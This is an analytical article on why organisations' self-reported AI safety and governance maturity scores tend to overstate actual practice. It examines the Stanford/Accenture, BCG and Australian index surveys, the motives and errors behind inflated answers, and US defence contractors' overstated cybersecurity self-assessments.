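# Self-reported AI safety maturity: why surveys of organisations overstate it and how to correct for it

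## What AI governance maturity surveys measure

AI governance is the set of rules, roles and routines for controlling how an organisation builds, buys and uses artificial intelligence. It covers who may approve a new system, how staff check for risks before release, what suppliers must document, and who monitors the system once it is running. Safety maturity is how fully an organisation has implemented the processes and controls meant to keep its AI systems safe. Surveys usually call it responsible AI maturity, but that label covers more than safety, so a statement of a model's carbon emissions can count towards the score alongside a test for harmful behaviour.

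Survey designers score each organisation's practice using a maturity model, a series of defined levels from no practice to complete practice. Software engineers and project managers were judging their own processes this way before AI governance existed. In a typical AI maturity model, an organisation at the lowest level has no plan for handling AI risks, while one at the highest level has working controls across all its systems and people whose job is to anticipate new risks.

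Consulting firms run several of the large surveys. Accenture runs its survey with Stanford University, BCG collected 1,221 responses in 2025, and McKinsey collected about 500 for *State of AI trust in 2026*. Australia's National Artificial Intelligence Centre, a government body, sponsors Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025*, which is based on 418 people who make decisions about AI in their organisations. Academic researchers use interviews more often than surveys. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of industry practice, of which 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys.

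These scores then reach researchers, investors, governments and businesses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compendium that other researchers draw on, reports an average maturity of 2.3 on a four-level scale. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), which is based on voluntary company disclosures, gives investors a checklist for questioning companies and principles for voting shares. The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025) uses maturity figures to urge both governments and companies to act. An Australian government web page, *Discover your responsible AI maturity*, points businesses to a tool for scoring themselves and comparing the result with their peers.

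### A reported score and its errors

Most of these figures rest on self-report, meaning an answer that comes from the organisation or its staff and that nobody else checks. The person who answers on the organisation's behalf is the informant. Overstatement is any excess of reported over actual maturity, whatever its cause. An informant may misread the question, or may know the policy and not know that two of the five product teams ignore it. Social desirability bias is one cause among these: the systematic gap between the truth and an answer shaped by what others, or the informant, would approve of. (Managers have particular reasons to shade their answers, which the next section takes up.)

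For one organisation, the pieces fit together like this:

*reported score = true score + systematic bias + random error*

An organisation's true score is the score it would get if every answer were correct under the survey's own definitions. Systematic bias is the average amount by which answers across the whole sample are too high or too low. Random error is the remaining variation in individual answers, which has no common direction and can come from a slip, a guess, or one informant being stricter than another.

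Averaging over *n* organisations reduces random error but not bias. If the random errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, their contribution to the average has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, which shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose that organisations overstate their maturity by 10 points out of 100 on average and that random error has a standard deviation of 20 points. Random error then typically moves the average by 2 points with 100 respondents, about 0.6 with 1,000 and 0.2 with 10,000, while the bias remains 10 points. A large sample therefore produces a narrow margin of error around the wrong number, which misleads readers who take the margin as a sign of accuracy.

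Comparing two regions' average scores is safer than relying on the scores themselves only if organisations in both regions overstate their maturity by the same amount, because the bias then cancels out. Otherwise, part of the difference between the averages is bias. The same is true when comparing two years of the same survey.

### The Stanford and Accenture survey

*Responsible AI in the Global Context*, by Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, documents its survey well enough to serve as a model case. The paper, presented in June 2025 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, includes the questionnaire, the scoring rules and the distribution of results. The researchers collected 1,000 complete responses in February and March 2024, one per organisation, across 19 industries. Accenture's *From compliance to confidence*, a report for business readers on the same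 responses, gives the number of countries as 22.

The sample covers a narrow range of businesses. The questionnaire screened out organisations with annual revenue below 500 million dollars and respondents with no visibility into decisions about responsible AI. Reuel and colleagues also targeted companies that either named specific AI risks or expected AI regulation within five years. They describe the respondents as C-suite only (chief executives and other chief officers), but the questionnaire also admitted board members and directors of AI engineering who report to a chief officer.

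An outside firm recruited respondents through LinkedIn, partnerships and other channels, and rewarded them for taking part. It used a double opt-in, so people had to confirm that they wanted to join. The researchers screened out responses with unusually short completion times or uniform answers. They call participation anonymous, but participants were told in the consent information that identities and responses would stay "strictly confidential". Confidentiality is weaker than anonymity, because the researcher can still link an answer to a person or organisation and only promises not to reveal the link.

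### From answers to levels

Each organisation received two scores. Organisational maturity covers governance structures and processes, such as board sponsorship, risk management, procurement, monitoring and training. Operational maturity covers concrete measures applied to AI systems, such as red teaming (attacking one's own system to find weaknesses) and logging outputs.

An organisational question usually offers five descriptions, one per level, and the informant picks the one that fits best. On monitoring after release, for example, an organisation earns 0 points if it has no specific process, 25 if technical teams do some general monitoring, 50 if it has defined or is rolling out a central plan, 75 if it has a fully operational system, and 100 if that system also looks continuously for new risks. The organisational score is the simple average of the scores on these questions.

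The three middle levels are each 25 points wide, so an informant who picks one description too high on every question raises the organisation by a whole level. The overstatement on any single question is small, and the choice between a plan "rolling out" and a system in full operation depends partly on the informant's mood.

The operational score works differently, in four steps.

1. The informant ticks which of 13 listed risks are relevant to the organisation.
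2. For the risks ticked, the informant rates each listed measure as not applied, under assessment, ad hoc, rolling out or "fully operationalized".
3. A measure earns 100 points if "fully operationalized" and 0 otherwise.
4. The score is the average over the relevant measures, which makes it simply the percentage of them that are "fully operationalized".

Reuel and colleagues weighted all measures equally because, they argue, a measure's importance depends on context and no general weighting would be defensible. That is reasonable, but it means a company with strong red teaming and no carbon reporting can get the same score as one with strong carbon reporting and no red teaming.

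Two features of the operational rule deserve more suspicion. The first is that the questionnaire defines "fully operationalized" as "We require this measure to be implemented" for all relevant systems, so a company with a firm rule and patchy compliance can honestly tick that box. The second is that a measure counts towards the average only if the company ticks the risk it addresses. A company that has fully adopted all six listed measures against misuse and overreliance, but none of the seven for accountability, scores 46 across those two groups if it ticks both risks and 100 if it ticks only misuse and overreliance. According to Accenture, companies ticked 4.4 of the 13 risks on average and were probably underestimating their exposure. Reuel and colleagues found that each additional risk ticked was associated with an operational score about 0.65 points lower. They suggest that many risks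 are hard to manage at once, which may be true, but the scoring rule could produce the same pattern.

The same score bands turn both averages into levels:

| Level | Score | Organisational maturity | Operational maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 to 12.5 | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Assessing | 12.5 to 37.5 | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Determined | 37.5 to 62.5 | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Managed | 62.5 to 87.5 | 63.4% | 6.0% |
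| Optimized | 87.5 to 100 | 8.9% | 0.8% |

So 9% of organisations reached the top organisational level and 0.8%, or eight companies, the top operational one. None reached both.

### Why the two scores differ

Reuel and colleagues interpret the gap as one between planning and execution. In their reading, organisations have formal structures but lag in implementation, so they may look better prepared than they are. This is plausible, because a board can adopt a policy in an afternoon, while testing every model for bias takes staff and months of work.

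The organisational and operational scores are calculated differently. A company that is rolling out every relevant measure but has finished none gets an operational score of 0, which puts it at the level described as one where the organisation "does not mitigate identified risks on a system level". If each step on the rating scale earned 25 points, as on the organisational questions, the same answers would score 75 and put the company at the Managed level.

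This difference in scoring could explain the whole gap. The paper gives the full spread of answers for only two groups of measures, those on human interaction with AI and those on data quality. In both, about 46% of the ratings were "fully operationalized", so the published rule gives an average of about 46. With 25 points per step, the average becomes about 80, which is higher than the mean organisational score of about 70 according to the paper's regression results.

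However, this rescoring is too generous. On the organisational questions about monitoring and risk identification, a fully operational process scores only 75, and one still being rolled out scores 50. Applying those values to the measures, with 25 for ad hoc use and 0 for assessment, gives an average of about 55. The harsher scoring therefore accounts for perhaps 9 of the 24 points between these two groups' scores, leaving 15. This suggests that both explanations are partly right, but the estimate is rough and may not apply to other groups, most of which had fewer finished measures.

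The remaining points may not reflect a lag in practice either. Respondents may overstate broad processes more than specific measures, or may know the processes better. The survey cannot distinguish between these possibilities without an outside benchmark, which is evidence about the same practice that does not come from the respondents themselves.

How a report describes a maturity stage also affects how mature companies appear. Accenture sorted the same 1,000 companies into four stages instead of five, giving equal weight to organisational, operational and generative AI scores. It placed 8% at the first stage, 78% at the second, 14% at the third and none at the fourth, and described the 78% as companies that "have established a responsible AI program". When the World Economic Forum published the 2025 round, with 1,500 companies, it combined the first two stages and reported that 81% remained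 in the early stages of responsible AI. The comparable figure for 2024 is 86%. Because the second stage is presented as an achievement in one report and as an early stage in the other, the share of companies in it is hard to interpret without checking what the stage requires.

### What the researchers concede

Reuel and colleagues write that surveys tend towards a positive response bias compared with other ways of collecting data. They list social desirability bias, convenience sampling (taking the respondents who are easy to reach), non-response bias and self-selection among the weaknesses of their own survey. The last three concern who answers. If companies that take AI risks seriously are keener to fill in a half-hour questionnaire about them, the average will be too high for large companies in general, even if every answer is true. The screening also biases the average upwards, and may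 partly explain why the bottom level of organisational maturity is empty.

The researchers also note that some questions lacked a "Not Applicable" option, which can force an informant to choose an answer that does not fit. They accept that culture may affect how people respond, which matters for their regional ranking. That ranking places Singapore and Japan near the top for organisational maturity and Latin America at the bottom, but it is sound only if informants in every region overstate by about the same amount.

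The paper lists anonymity, pre-testing, indirect questions, response timing and reverse-coding as techniques against these biases, but it does so in a single sentence and gives no estimate of how much any of them helped. Indirect questions are designed so that nobody can work out an individual respondent's sensitive answer. Reverse-coding words some items so that the favourable answer is at the opposite end of the scale, which catches people who tick the same column throughout. It is also unclear where some of these techniques were used in the scores, because every question in the published questionnaire that feeds a maturity score asks directly about the informant's own organisation, with answers ordered from least to most mature.

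## Why respondents overstate their organisation's maturity

Each technique for reducing biased answers works only on some causes of bias. Anonymity may help a manager who fears a lawsuit to answer truthfully, but it won't correct the answer of one who sincerely believes that her review process works. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), which reviews studies that check people's answers against records, therefore advises researchers to find out why respondents misreport before choosing a remedy.

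On one account, social desirability bias arises when respondents expect someone to judge their answers against a norm. The norm is the respondent's estimate of what people in the relevant group think one should answer. Respondents whose true answer falls short of the norm weigh the downside of violating it by answering truthfully against the discomfort of misreporting. In a maturity survey the norm usually lies near the top of the scale, since few managers expect their peers to approve of "no specific process".

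### Three motives

Bursztyn and colleagues distinguish three sources of the bias: material costs, social image and self-image.

A candid answer can have tangible consequences, such as a legal penalty or a lost job. For example, a company may have tested its hiring software, found a bias against older applicants and not fixed it. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, point out that thorough testing leaves a paper trail, which gives companies a reason not to document it. An opponent in court may look for evidence that the company knew of a flaw and did not act. HR Law Watch (2026), an employment-law blog, gives a similar warning about bias audits and assessments of suppliers' tools. If the company's head of compliance answers a survey frankly, that answer could also be used as evidence.

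A recent US ruling suggests that a compliance head can tick "we test for bias" at little legal risk while the results stay confidential. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over Workday's hiring software, the plaintiffs asked for the company's bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that a magistrate judge refused the request in May 2026. She held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of court, protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results to advise the company. She also held that Workday had not waived the privilege by stating in a published fact sheet that it tests for bias. This is one ruling on one set of facts, but if results stay confidential, a survey that asks only whether tests exist will miss any failings they found.

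Social image, the wish to look good to others, may lead a chief executive who expects investors to read the survey results to describe a half-built framework as finished. Investors sometimes do read them. Thomson Reuters Foundation shares its survey data with investors so that they can compare companies with their peers, and ten investors managing 1.2 trillion dollars support the project. ISS-Corporate reports that 58% of investors in an annual survey want companies with significant AI use to apply a global risk evaluation framework now.

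It is less clear whether overstating maturity is financially rewarding, and the closest evidence concerns claims about AI capability, not safety. In *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, Wen and Guo (2026) studied Chinese listed companies from 2018 to mid-2025. They scored how heavily each company promoted AI in its financial reports and investor slides, then compared that score with the company's patents, AI assets and pay for technical staff. Promotion did not predict later investment. Companies with inflated claims had unusually high share returns three to six months after disclosure and unusually low returns over the following six months. If investors treat safety claims similarly, executives whose pay depends on the short-term share price would benefit from overstating maturity, even though the market later corrects the price.

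Strictly speaking, a higher share price is a material gain, and Bursztyn and colleagues group the hope of future benefits with material costs, so the executive's motives are mixed. A survey that publishes results by company name cannot use anonymity to counter either motive, and its designer has to ask for evidence instead.

Self-image is the wish to think well of oneself, and it needs no audience. Suppose a governance lead designed her company's review process and must now say whether it is "fully operational". The question is partly about her own competence. People protect a good opinion of themselves by attending to some facts and forgetting others, according to research that Bursztyn and colleagues cite. She may remember the chatbot her reviewers stopped but not the three tools that the marketing team launched without asking. (She may have a material motive too: Deng and colleagues found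 that some practitioners' performance targets now include good documentation of AI systems.)

The remedy depends on why respondents overstate. Where they fear material costs, Bursztyn and colleagues recommend protecting their identity as credibly as possible, including through indirect questions if respondents can follow the instructions. Protecting privacy also helps where respondents worry about how others see them, and simpler methods may be enough. It doesn't help where they are protecting their self-image, because the governance lead still knows what she is admitting. In that case, they suggest asking about peers, starting the question with a remark that companies vary in their progress, or paying for accuracy where a record exists to check the answer. They find little evidence for asking about peers and mixed evidence for forgiving wording, so both are reasonable to try but unproven.

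### Impression management and self-deception

Paulhus (1984), in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, found that the questionnaires then commonly used to detect socially desirable answers measured two different tendencies. Impression management is presenting oneself favourably to an audience, usually on purpose. Self-deception is holding an inflated view of oneself and reporting it honestly. When Paulhus compared anonymous with public answers, scores on the scales most closely tied to impression management rose the most in public.

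Respondents who worry about material consequences or their social image mainly engage in impression management, while those protecting their self-image mainly engage in self-deception. This isn't always so, since a governance lead may know that her process is failing and still find it too painful to admit it in the survey.

Researchers can test for impression management by promising anonymity to a random half of the sample. If the other half report higher maturity, the difference measures how much the promise reduced impression management. It does not measure self-deception, which raises both halves' scores alike. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that the answers are accurate, particularly as respondents may not have believed the promise.

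Paulhus recommended controlling for impression management but not for self-deception. He was writing about personality tests, where an inflated self-image may be part of the personality being measured. A maturity survey is meant to measure the organisation, so an inflated answer is an error even if the respondent believes it. Later questionnaires measure both tendencies in individual respondents, but those scores are weak evidence of what the company does.

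### Answering for an organisation

Most of the evidence in *The Social Desirability Atlas* comes from people answering about themselves, such as voters and smokers. In a maturity survey, a respondent answers for hundreds or thousands of colleagues, and so has different motives.

Loyalty can lead respondents to overstate their organisation's maturity. Exaggerating one's own virtues can feel dishonest, while presenting an employer in a good light can feel like part of the job. A low score also exposes colleagues who had no say in the answer. People describing their employer therefore probably feel less discomfort about misreporting than people describing their own conduct, and they may feel more social pressure to answer favourably.

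Another reason is that legal or communications staff may review and change the informant's answers before the company submits them. Eichen and colleagues advise companies that the safest course is to disclose nothing from red teaming done for legal advice, or to keep any disclosure "as minimal and high-level as possible", because even a summary may waive privilege for the documents behind it. A lawyer who applied this advice to a questionnaire would delete the number of failed tests but keep the statement that a testing programme exists. Internal review also weakens anonymity, because the informant's colleagues see the draft even if the researcher promises not to find out who answered.

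The informant may also not know how mature the organisation's practices are. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States. Some, mostly at larger companies, assumed that other teams were handling the responsible use of AI. One said he was "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Eichen and colleagues advise companies, on legal grounds, to restrict red-teaming findings to as few employees as possible, so an informant may know that a test took place but not that the system failed it. Deng and colleagues note that a company that builds on another firm's model often has little insight into how that firm designed it.

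Partial knowledge can bias answers even when nobody wants to look good, and the direction of the bias depends on the question. Suppose two of a company's five product teams ignore the rule on testing, and the informant knows the work of two teams picked at random. The chance that both of those teams follow the rule is 3/5 × 2/4, or 30%. If informants generalise from what they see, 30% of those in such companies will honestly report that every team complies. Informants in a fully compliant company can't make the opposite error this way, because they never see a team that breaks the rule. Answers to questions about whether *all* systems have a control therefore overstate maturity.

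Questions about whether *any* team has a practice lead respondents to understate maturity instead. If only one of the five teams does red teaming, an informant who knows two of them will miss it 60% of the time.

### Other causes of inflated answers

Researchers can measure two kinds of error by checking survey answers against an outside benchmark. For a desirable practice, the false positive rate is the share of organisations without the practice that report having it, and the false negative rate is the share of organisations with it that deny having it. Random slips produce both kinds of error, while social desirability produces mostly false positives. Bursztyn and colleagues use this asymmetry to argue that misreporting in their studies is not just noise. In one Norwegian experiment on voting, overreporting was 4.2% by telephone and 2.8% online, while underreporting was 0.3% in both.

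For organisations, the asymmetry shows only that most errors are false positives. Informants who see just two teams out of five also produce mostly false positives, even with no wish to impress. The comparison of telephone and online answers is more informative, because the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other, which changed the social pressure but not what respondents knew. Researchers need to rule out several other causes before they blame a high score on vanity or fear.

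Vague terms let informants who want their organisation to look good choose the flattering reading without lying. Without that motive, vagueness should scatter answers in both directions. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 77% said that a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like was a challenge for them or their team. Clear definitions help, as do anchoring vignettes, in which every respondent rates the same fictional case. For example, a designer could describe a company that monitors three of its five AI systems and ask each informant to rate its maturity. Informants who rate it high are using the scale generously, and the designer can adjust their other answers.

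Surveys can overstate maturity by mistaking policy for practice. Thomson Reuters Foundation examined public information on 2,972 companies and found that 31% claimed to have AI training programmes, while 12% offered structured training with comprehensive coverage. Some companies may train staff well but publish few details, so the true gap could be smaller. Deng and colleagues describe a more persistent problem, "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator but change little. Legal scholars documented it earlier in companies' responses to anti-discrimination and privacy law. An informant at such a company can truthfully report having an ethics committee, so a survey that asks only about committees will miss the problem. Asking when the committee last stopped or changed a product would reveal more about what the company does in practice.

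Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, including statements that contradict each other. A survey that asks managers to agree or disagree that "we have clear accountability for AI" will record this habit as maturity. The Stanford and Accenture survey avoids much of the problem in its organisational questions by asking informants to choose between descriptions.

**Careless or fraudulent respondents.** If a share *c* of respondents answer a yes-or-no question at random and the true prevalence is *p*, then:

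*recorded prevalence = (1 − c) × p + c/2*

If 10% of respondents answer at random, a practice that 5% of organisations have appears to be present in 9.5%, and one that 95% have appears to be present in 90.5%. Careless answers therefore inflate estimates for rare practices and lower them for common ones. This matters for advanced controls because few organisations report having them. Only 14% of respondents to Smith and colleagues' survey reported adversarial testing or red teaming.

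Fraud is more likely to push answers upwards, since someone who invents a job to earn a fee will probably describe the kind of company where they think a person with that job should work. Jobs are hard to check on paid panels. Smith and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and invited those who listed product management as their field. About half then described themselves as product managers and a quarter as working in product marketing. This shows how loose a self-declared job category can be, though it isn't evidence of fraud. *AI Where It Matters* (2025), a study of Microsoft developers, used attention checks (questions that catch people who are not reading) and screened out patterned answers, but these methods are less effective against people who lie carefully than against careless respondents.

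A survey can overstate maturity when keener organisations are more likely to take part. *From Challenge to Change* (2025), which covers companies' adoption of AI, warns that its survey may over-represent early adopters. Smith and colleagues raise a similar concern about their interviewees, some of whom they found through earlier participants' recommendations. Suppose half of all companies have a true score of 60 and half a true score of 40, and that 20% of the first group and 10% of the second respond. The survey average is then about 53 instead of 50, and better wording cannot correct this because every company already answered accurately.

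The table shows the patterns each cause tends to produce in the data. The remedies for the three motives largely follow Bursztyn and colleagues, and the other entries are based on how each cause works.

| Cause | Trace in the data | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Material costs | Ready answers on whether a practice exists, blanks on what it found | Credible anonymity or indirect questions |
| Social image | Higher scores when others can see who answered | Anonymity, or evidence if results carry the company's name |
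| Self-image | People rate a process they built above the rating its users give, even anonymously | Forgiving wording, questions about peers, rewards for accuracy |
| Partial knowledge | Informants in one organisation contradict each other | Several informants, a "don't know" option, questions about one team |
| Vague terms | Informants rate the same fictional company differently | Definitions and anchoring vignettes |
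| Policy mistaken for practice | High scores for policies, few recent examples of their use | Questions about dates, numbers and coverage |
| Habit of agreeing | Agreement with contradictory statements | Balanced statements or a choice of descriptions |
| Careless or fraudulent respondents | Very fast or uniform answers, surprisingly common rare practices | Attention checks, verified jobs and employers |
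| Keener organisations taking part | Respondents differ from non-respondents in size or public commitments | Random sampling from a full list, follow-up, weighting |

A trace can have more than one cause. Two informants may contradict each other because one knows less, because one is protecting her own work, or because they interpret "monitoring" differently. A survey designer with room for only one check should probably ask respondents for a recent example, which tests knowledge, practice and candour together.

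### When respondents understate

Bias can run in either direction, so it would be a mistake to subtract a fixed amount from every score. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025), a survey of AI practitioners, warns that respondents may have misrepresented their organisation's practices "either positively or negatively". Some respondents have good reasons to understate their organisation's maturity.

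Budget is the most obvious incentive to misstate a score. In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, responsible AI work got lower priority than other AI development. They also describe practitioners who invoke the risk of breaking regulations to win support from management. A governance lead in that position may find a low score useful for getting budget, especially if the survey firm sends the board a comparison with competitors. She might rate the same process generously for an outside ranking and harshly for an internal review. This is an inference from her incentives, and Deng and colleagues do not measure how often it happens.

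Some practices may be embarrassing to report. A log of known failures is a sign of maturity, but a plaintiff's lawyer could use it in court, so a cautious company may not mention it. AI use can also carry a stigma, and some employees hide theirs. *AI-washing* (2025), a study of how consumers judge companies' deception about their AI use, defines the term to include understating that use to avoid scrutiny.

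Understating AI use can raise a maturity score. A company that declares only four of its ten AI systems, and has controls on all four, appears to have complete coverage. If the other six have no controls, the true figure is 40%. Leaving a relevant risk unticked in the Stanford and Accenture survey can also raise the score. The survey designer has to work out whether respondents are likely to overstate or understate an answer, and separately whether doing so would raise or lower the score.

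The norm can vary within a company too. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions and rewards were "very tied to shipping stuff". On a team that admires speed, an engineer may not want to admit how many weeks the team spent on safety testing, particularly if her manager will see the answer.

Upward bias is still the sensible starting assumption when outsiders will read the results and everybody praises the practice being surveyed. But opposing biases cancel out only by luck, and a change in who answers can look like a change in maturity. Suppose chief executives overstate maturity by 10 points and governance leads understate it by 4. A sample split equally between them is 3 points too high on average. If governance leads make up 80% of the next year's sample, the average is 1.2 points too low, and maturity appears to have fallen by 4.2 points in companies that have changed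 nothing.

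## How large the overstatement is

The best-known figures on overstatement in AI maturity surveys compare a respondent's overall assessment of the organisation with the same respondent's answers about particular practices, so they lack an outside benchmark. Defence contracting and hospital care offer better evidence, because researchers can check some questionnaire answers there against inspections and official records.

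### Comparing one answer with another

From a 2021 survey, BCG concluded that about 55% of organisations had less advanced responsible AI programmes than they believed, including 54% of those that claimed full implementation. The survey covered managers and executives at 1,034 organisations with at least 2,000 employees. Respondents chose one of four descriptions of their programme: no progress, principles defined, partially implemented or fully implemented. They also answered 21 questions about seven topics, including safety, fairness and accountability. BCG judged how advanced the programmes were by sorting organisations with similar answers to the 21 questions into four groups: lagging, developing, advanced and leading.

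The two sets of answers look far apart. While 35% of respondents claimed full implementation, only 21% of organisations reached the leading group. And 13% of respondents chose one of the two lowest descriptions, but 48% of organisations were in the two lowest groups.

Part of this gap may come from the labels. BCG does not explain how the four descriptions correspond to the four groups. A company that has rolled out a fairness policy in half its divisions has "partially implemented" responsible AI in the ordinary sense, but BCG may have counted it as overestimating its progress if its other answers put it in the developing group. The claim of full implementation is easier to judge, since the leading group had reached maturity on all seven topics.

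The headline figure also counts overstatement but not understatement. If 46% of the organisations claiming full implementation were right, they made up about 16% of all organisations, while the leading group made up 21%. So around 5% of organisations, or nearly a quarter of the leaders, apparently rated themselves lower overall than their detailed answers implied.

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) makes a similar comparison with more recent data. Fifth Quadrant asked respondents to rate their organisation's performance from 0 to 10 in several areas, and separately asked which of 45 practices it had implemented. On human control of AI, 58% rated their organisation 8 or more, while 23% had implemented specific oversight measures for systems that learn or act autonomously. The summary calls this kind of gap the "most significant discovery" of the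 index and describes the list of practices as "actual implementation".

But the list of practices is self-report too. Suppose that the rating and the list measure the same thing on the same scale. Then:

*gap = (true level + bias in the rating) − (true level + bias in the list) = bias in the rating − bias in the list*

Subtracting the list score from the rating cancels out the true level, so the gap doesn't measure it. If respondents overstate by 20 points on both, the gap is zero. If they overstate by 20 on the rating and 5 on the list, the gap is 15. It is also 15 if the rating is right and respondents understate by 15 on the list because they don't know what other teams do. The BCG comparison has the same weakness, as does the gap between the two scores in the Stanford and Accenture survey. These comparisons show that respondents are inconsistent, so some of their answers must be wrong,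 but they don't show which ones or by how much.

### How the choice of questions changes the gap

The rating and the list don't measure quite the same thing. A bank whose staff approve every refund its chatbot proposes could fairly rate its human control at 9. If the chatbot follows fixed rules, the bank could also truthfully leave the box about self-learning or autonomous systems empty. Another practice on the list, mechanisms that let people intervene in critical AI decisions, matches the rating more closely, and 37% of respondents had implemented it. Comparing the rating with that practice instead shrinks the gap from 35 points to 21.

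The size of the gap also depends on the cut-off for high confidence. Another 30% of respondents rated their human control at 6 or 7. If Fifth Quadrant had counted them as confident, the total would have been 88% and the gap with the original practice 65 points. The same answers can therefore produce a gap of 21, 35 or 65 points, depending on two decisions by the analyst.

Reported gaps are also worth checking against the underlying percentages. Fifth Quadrant gives a gap of 33 points for testing and monitoring, but its own percentages give gaps of 20 points for testing (54% and 34%) and 25 points for monitoring and auditing (56% and 31%).

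The index gives less attention to a more convincing inconsistency. About 80% of respondents agreed that their organisation has a timely process for people to challenge its AI systems or their outcomes, but only 36% said that it had developed a formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions. A process can be timely without being formal, but the two statements are close enough that many respondents probably contradicted themselves. The first figure measures agreement with a statement and the second measures reported actions, so respondents' tendency to agree may explain some of the 44-point gap. The lower figure is probably nearer the truth, though only evidence from outside the survey could confirm that.

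### A claim that organisations do not overstate

Fifth Quadrant has also drawn the opposite conclusion, using an online self-assessment version of the index that nearly 250 organisations completed. On average they rated their own ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10 and scored 44 out of 100 on the index. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* concludes that these organisations "are not overstating their progress", because the rating is close to their measured maturity. It calls 44 "a fair reading of the national picture" because the 2025 panel averaged 43.

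The rating and the index measure different things, so comparing them means little, even if the rating is multiplied by ten to give 59, 15 points above the index score. The rating is an impression of ability. The index awards two points for each practice an organisation has implemented and one for each it plans, then weights five groups of practices equally. An organisation that plans every practice but has implemented none therefore scores 50.

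Fifth Quadrant reports how many practices organisations at each level had implemented, and these figures imply an average of about 14.5 out of 45 for the 2025 panel, or 32%. Roughly 11 of the 43 points in the panel's published average therefore come from practices that organisations say they intend to implement.

Members of the 2025 panel rated their organisation's capability to design and build a responsible AI system at 7.4 out of 10 but scored 43. If a rating of 5.9 with a score of 44 shows accuracy, the panel's higher rating with a similar score should show overstatement. The questions differ, which may explain some of the difference in ratings. People who use a self-assessment tool may also be more candid, since they want useful advice and aren't being paid to finish a questionnaire. That would be good news for designers of private diagnostic tools, but it wouldn't make the answers correct.

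The near-identical averages are weak evidence too. Two samples that both overstate by 15 points will agree with each other perfectly well. And these two samples agree on little except the average:

| | 2025 panel | Tool users |
|---|---|---|
| Average index score | 43 | 44 |
| Organisations scoring below 25 | 17% | 31% |
| Organisations scoring 70 or more | 12% | 21% |
| Engaged leadership on responsible AI | 28% | 53% |
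| Reviewed global best practice | 27% | 46% |
| Set up an AI risk or governance committee | 33% | 45% |
| Set up recourse for people whom AI harms | 30% | 21% |
| Oversight measures for self-learning or autonomous systems | 23% | 17% |

Tool users were almost twice as likely to report engaging their leadership, but less likely to report two of the controls that matter once a system is running. Their scores were also more spread out. These are two different populations that happened to have similar averages, so the similarity is no reason to think that either average describes Australian organisations in general.

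### Defence contractors' cybersecurity scores

For years, the US Defense Department has collected maturity scores that somebody can check. Contractors that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 cybersecurity requirements set by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They assess themselves and file a score with the department. A company that meets every requirement scores 110. It loses points for each requirement it misses, and more points for more dangerous gaps, down to a minimum score of −203.

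The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) assigns a self-assessment a confidence level of "Low" because the contractor generated the score. Yet according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the department had relied on companies' own statements that they met the requirements and had verified them only in some instances.

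Among the contractors whose scores were checked, two had overstated them by most of the scale. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company, filed a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. Out of a possible 313 points of deductions, MORSECORP had declared 6 and the consultant found 252. The company left the old score in place until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. It admitted these facts when it agreed to pay $4.6 million in a case brought by a whistleblower, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

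The gap was wider at LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama. Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) reports that LOGZONE gave itself a perfect 110, while government assessors gave it −170. In June 2026, the company agreed to pay about $507,000 to settle. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* notes that the claims are allegations only and that liability has not been determined. No whistleblower appears in the settlement, and Arnold & Porter think the difference between the scores probably drew the prosecutors' attention.

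The two cases can't be used to estimate how much the typical contractor overstates its score, because prosecutors pursue companies precisely when the gap is large. Extreme cases would occur even if contractors were right on average. Suppose that 10,000 contractors make errors that follow a bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 65 points. The largest overstatement among them would be around 250 points, about the same as MORSECORP's 246. The cases do show that a company that has met few of the requirements can give itself a nearly perfect score, even when a false score can bring a lawsuit.

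### Official assessments of contractors

A useful estimate would require government assessors to score a random sample of contractors. The overstatement would be the average amount by which the contractors' scores on file exceed the assessors' scores. The official figures in circulation do not meet this standard.

The nearest figure comes from the Pentagon's own assessment centre. Its director said in 2022 that three-quarters of the 220 contractors assessed over three years had failed to implement the baseline controls and had needed an agreement to fix the problems, according to *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*, an article on the cybersecurity news site README. Another senior official says in Government Executive's *Contractors’ Reluctance to Work With the Pentagon on Cybersecurity Is Leaving Vulnerabilities* (2022) that most vendors fail.

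A failed assessment is evidence of overstatement only if the contractor had claimed to pass, and many apparently had not, so this result does not show that three-quarters of contractors overstated their scores. In an annual survey that the compliance firm CyberSheath commissions, contractors reported an average score of −25 in 2022, so as a group they were openly admitting to serious gaps. The pass rate is also a crude measure, because it counts a contractor that misses a few minor requirements the same as one that misses nearly all of them.

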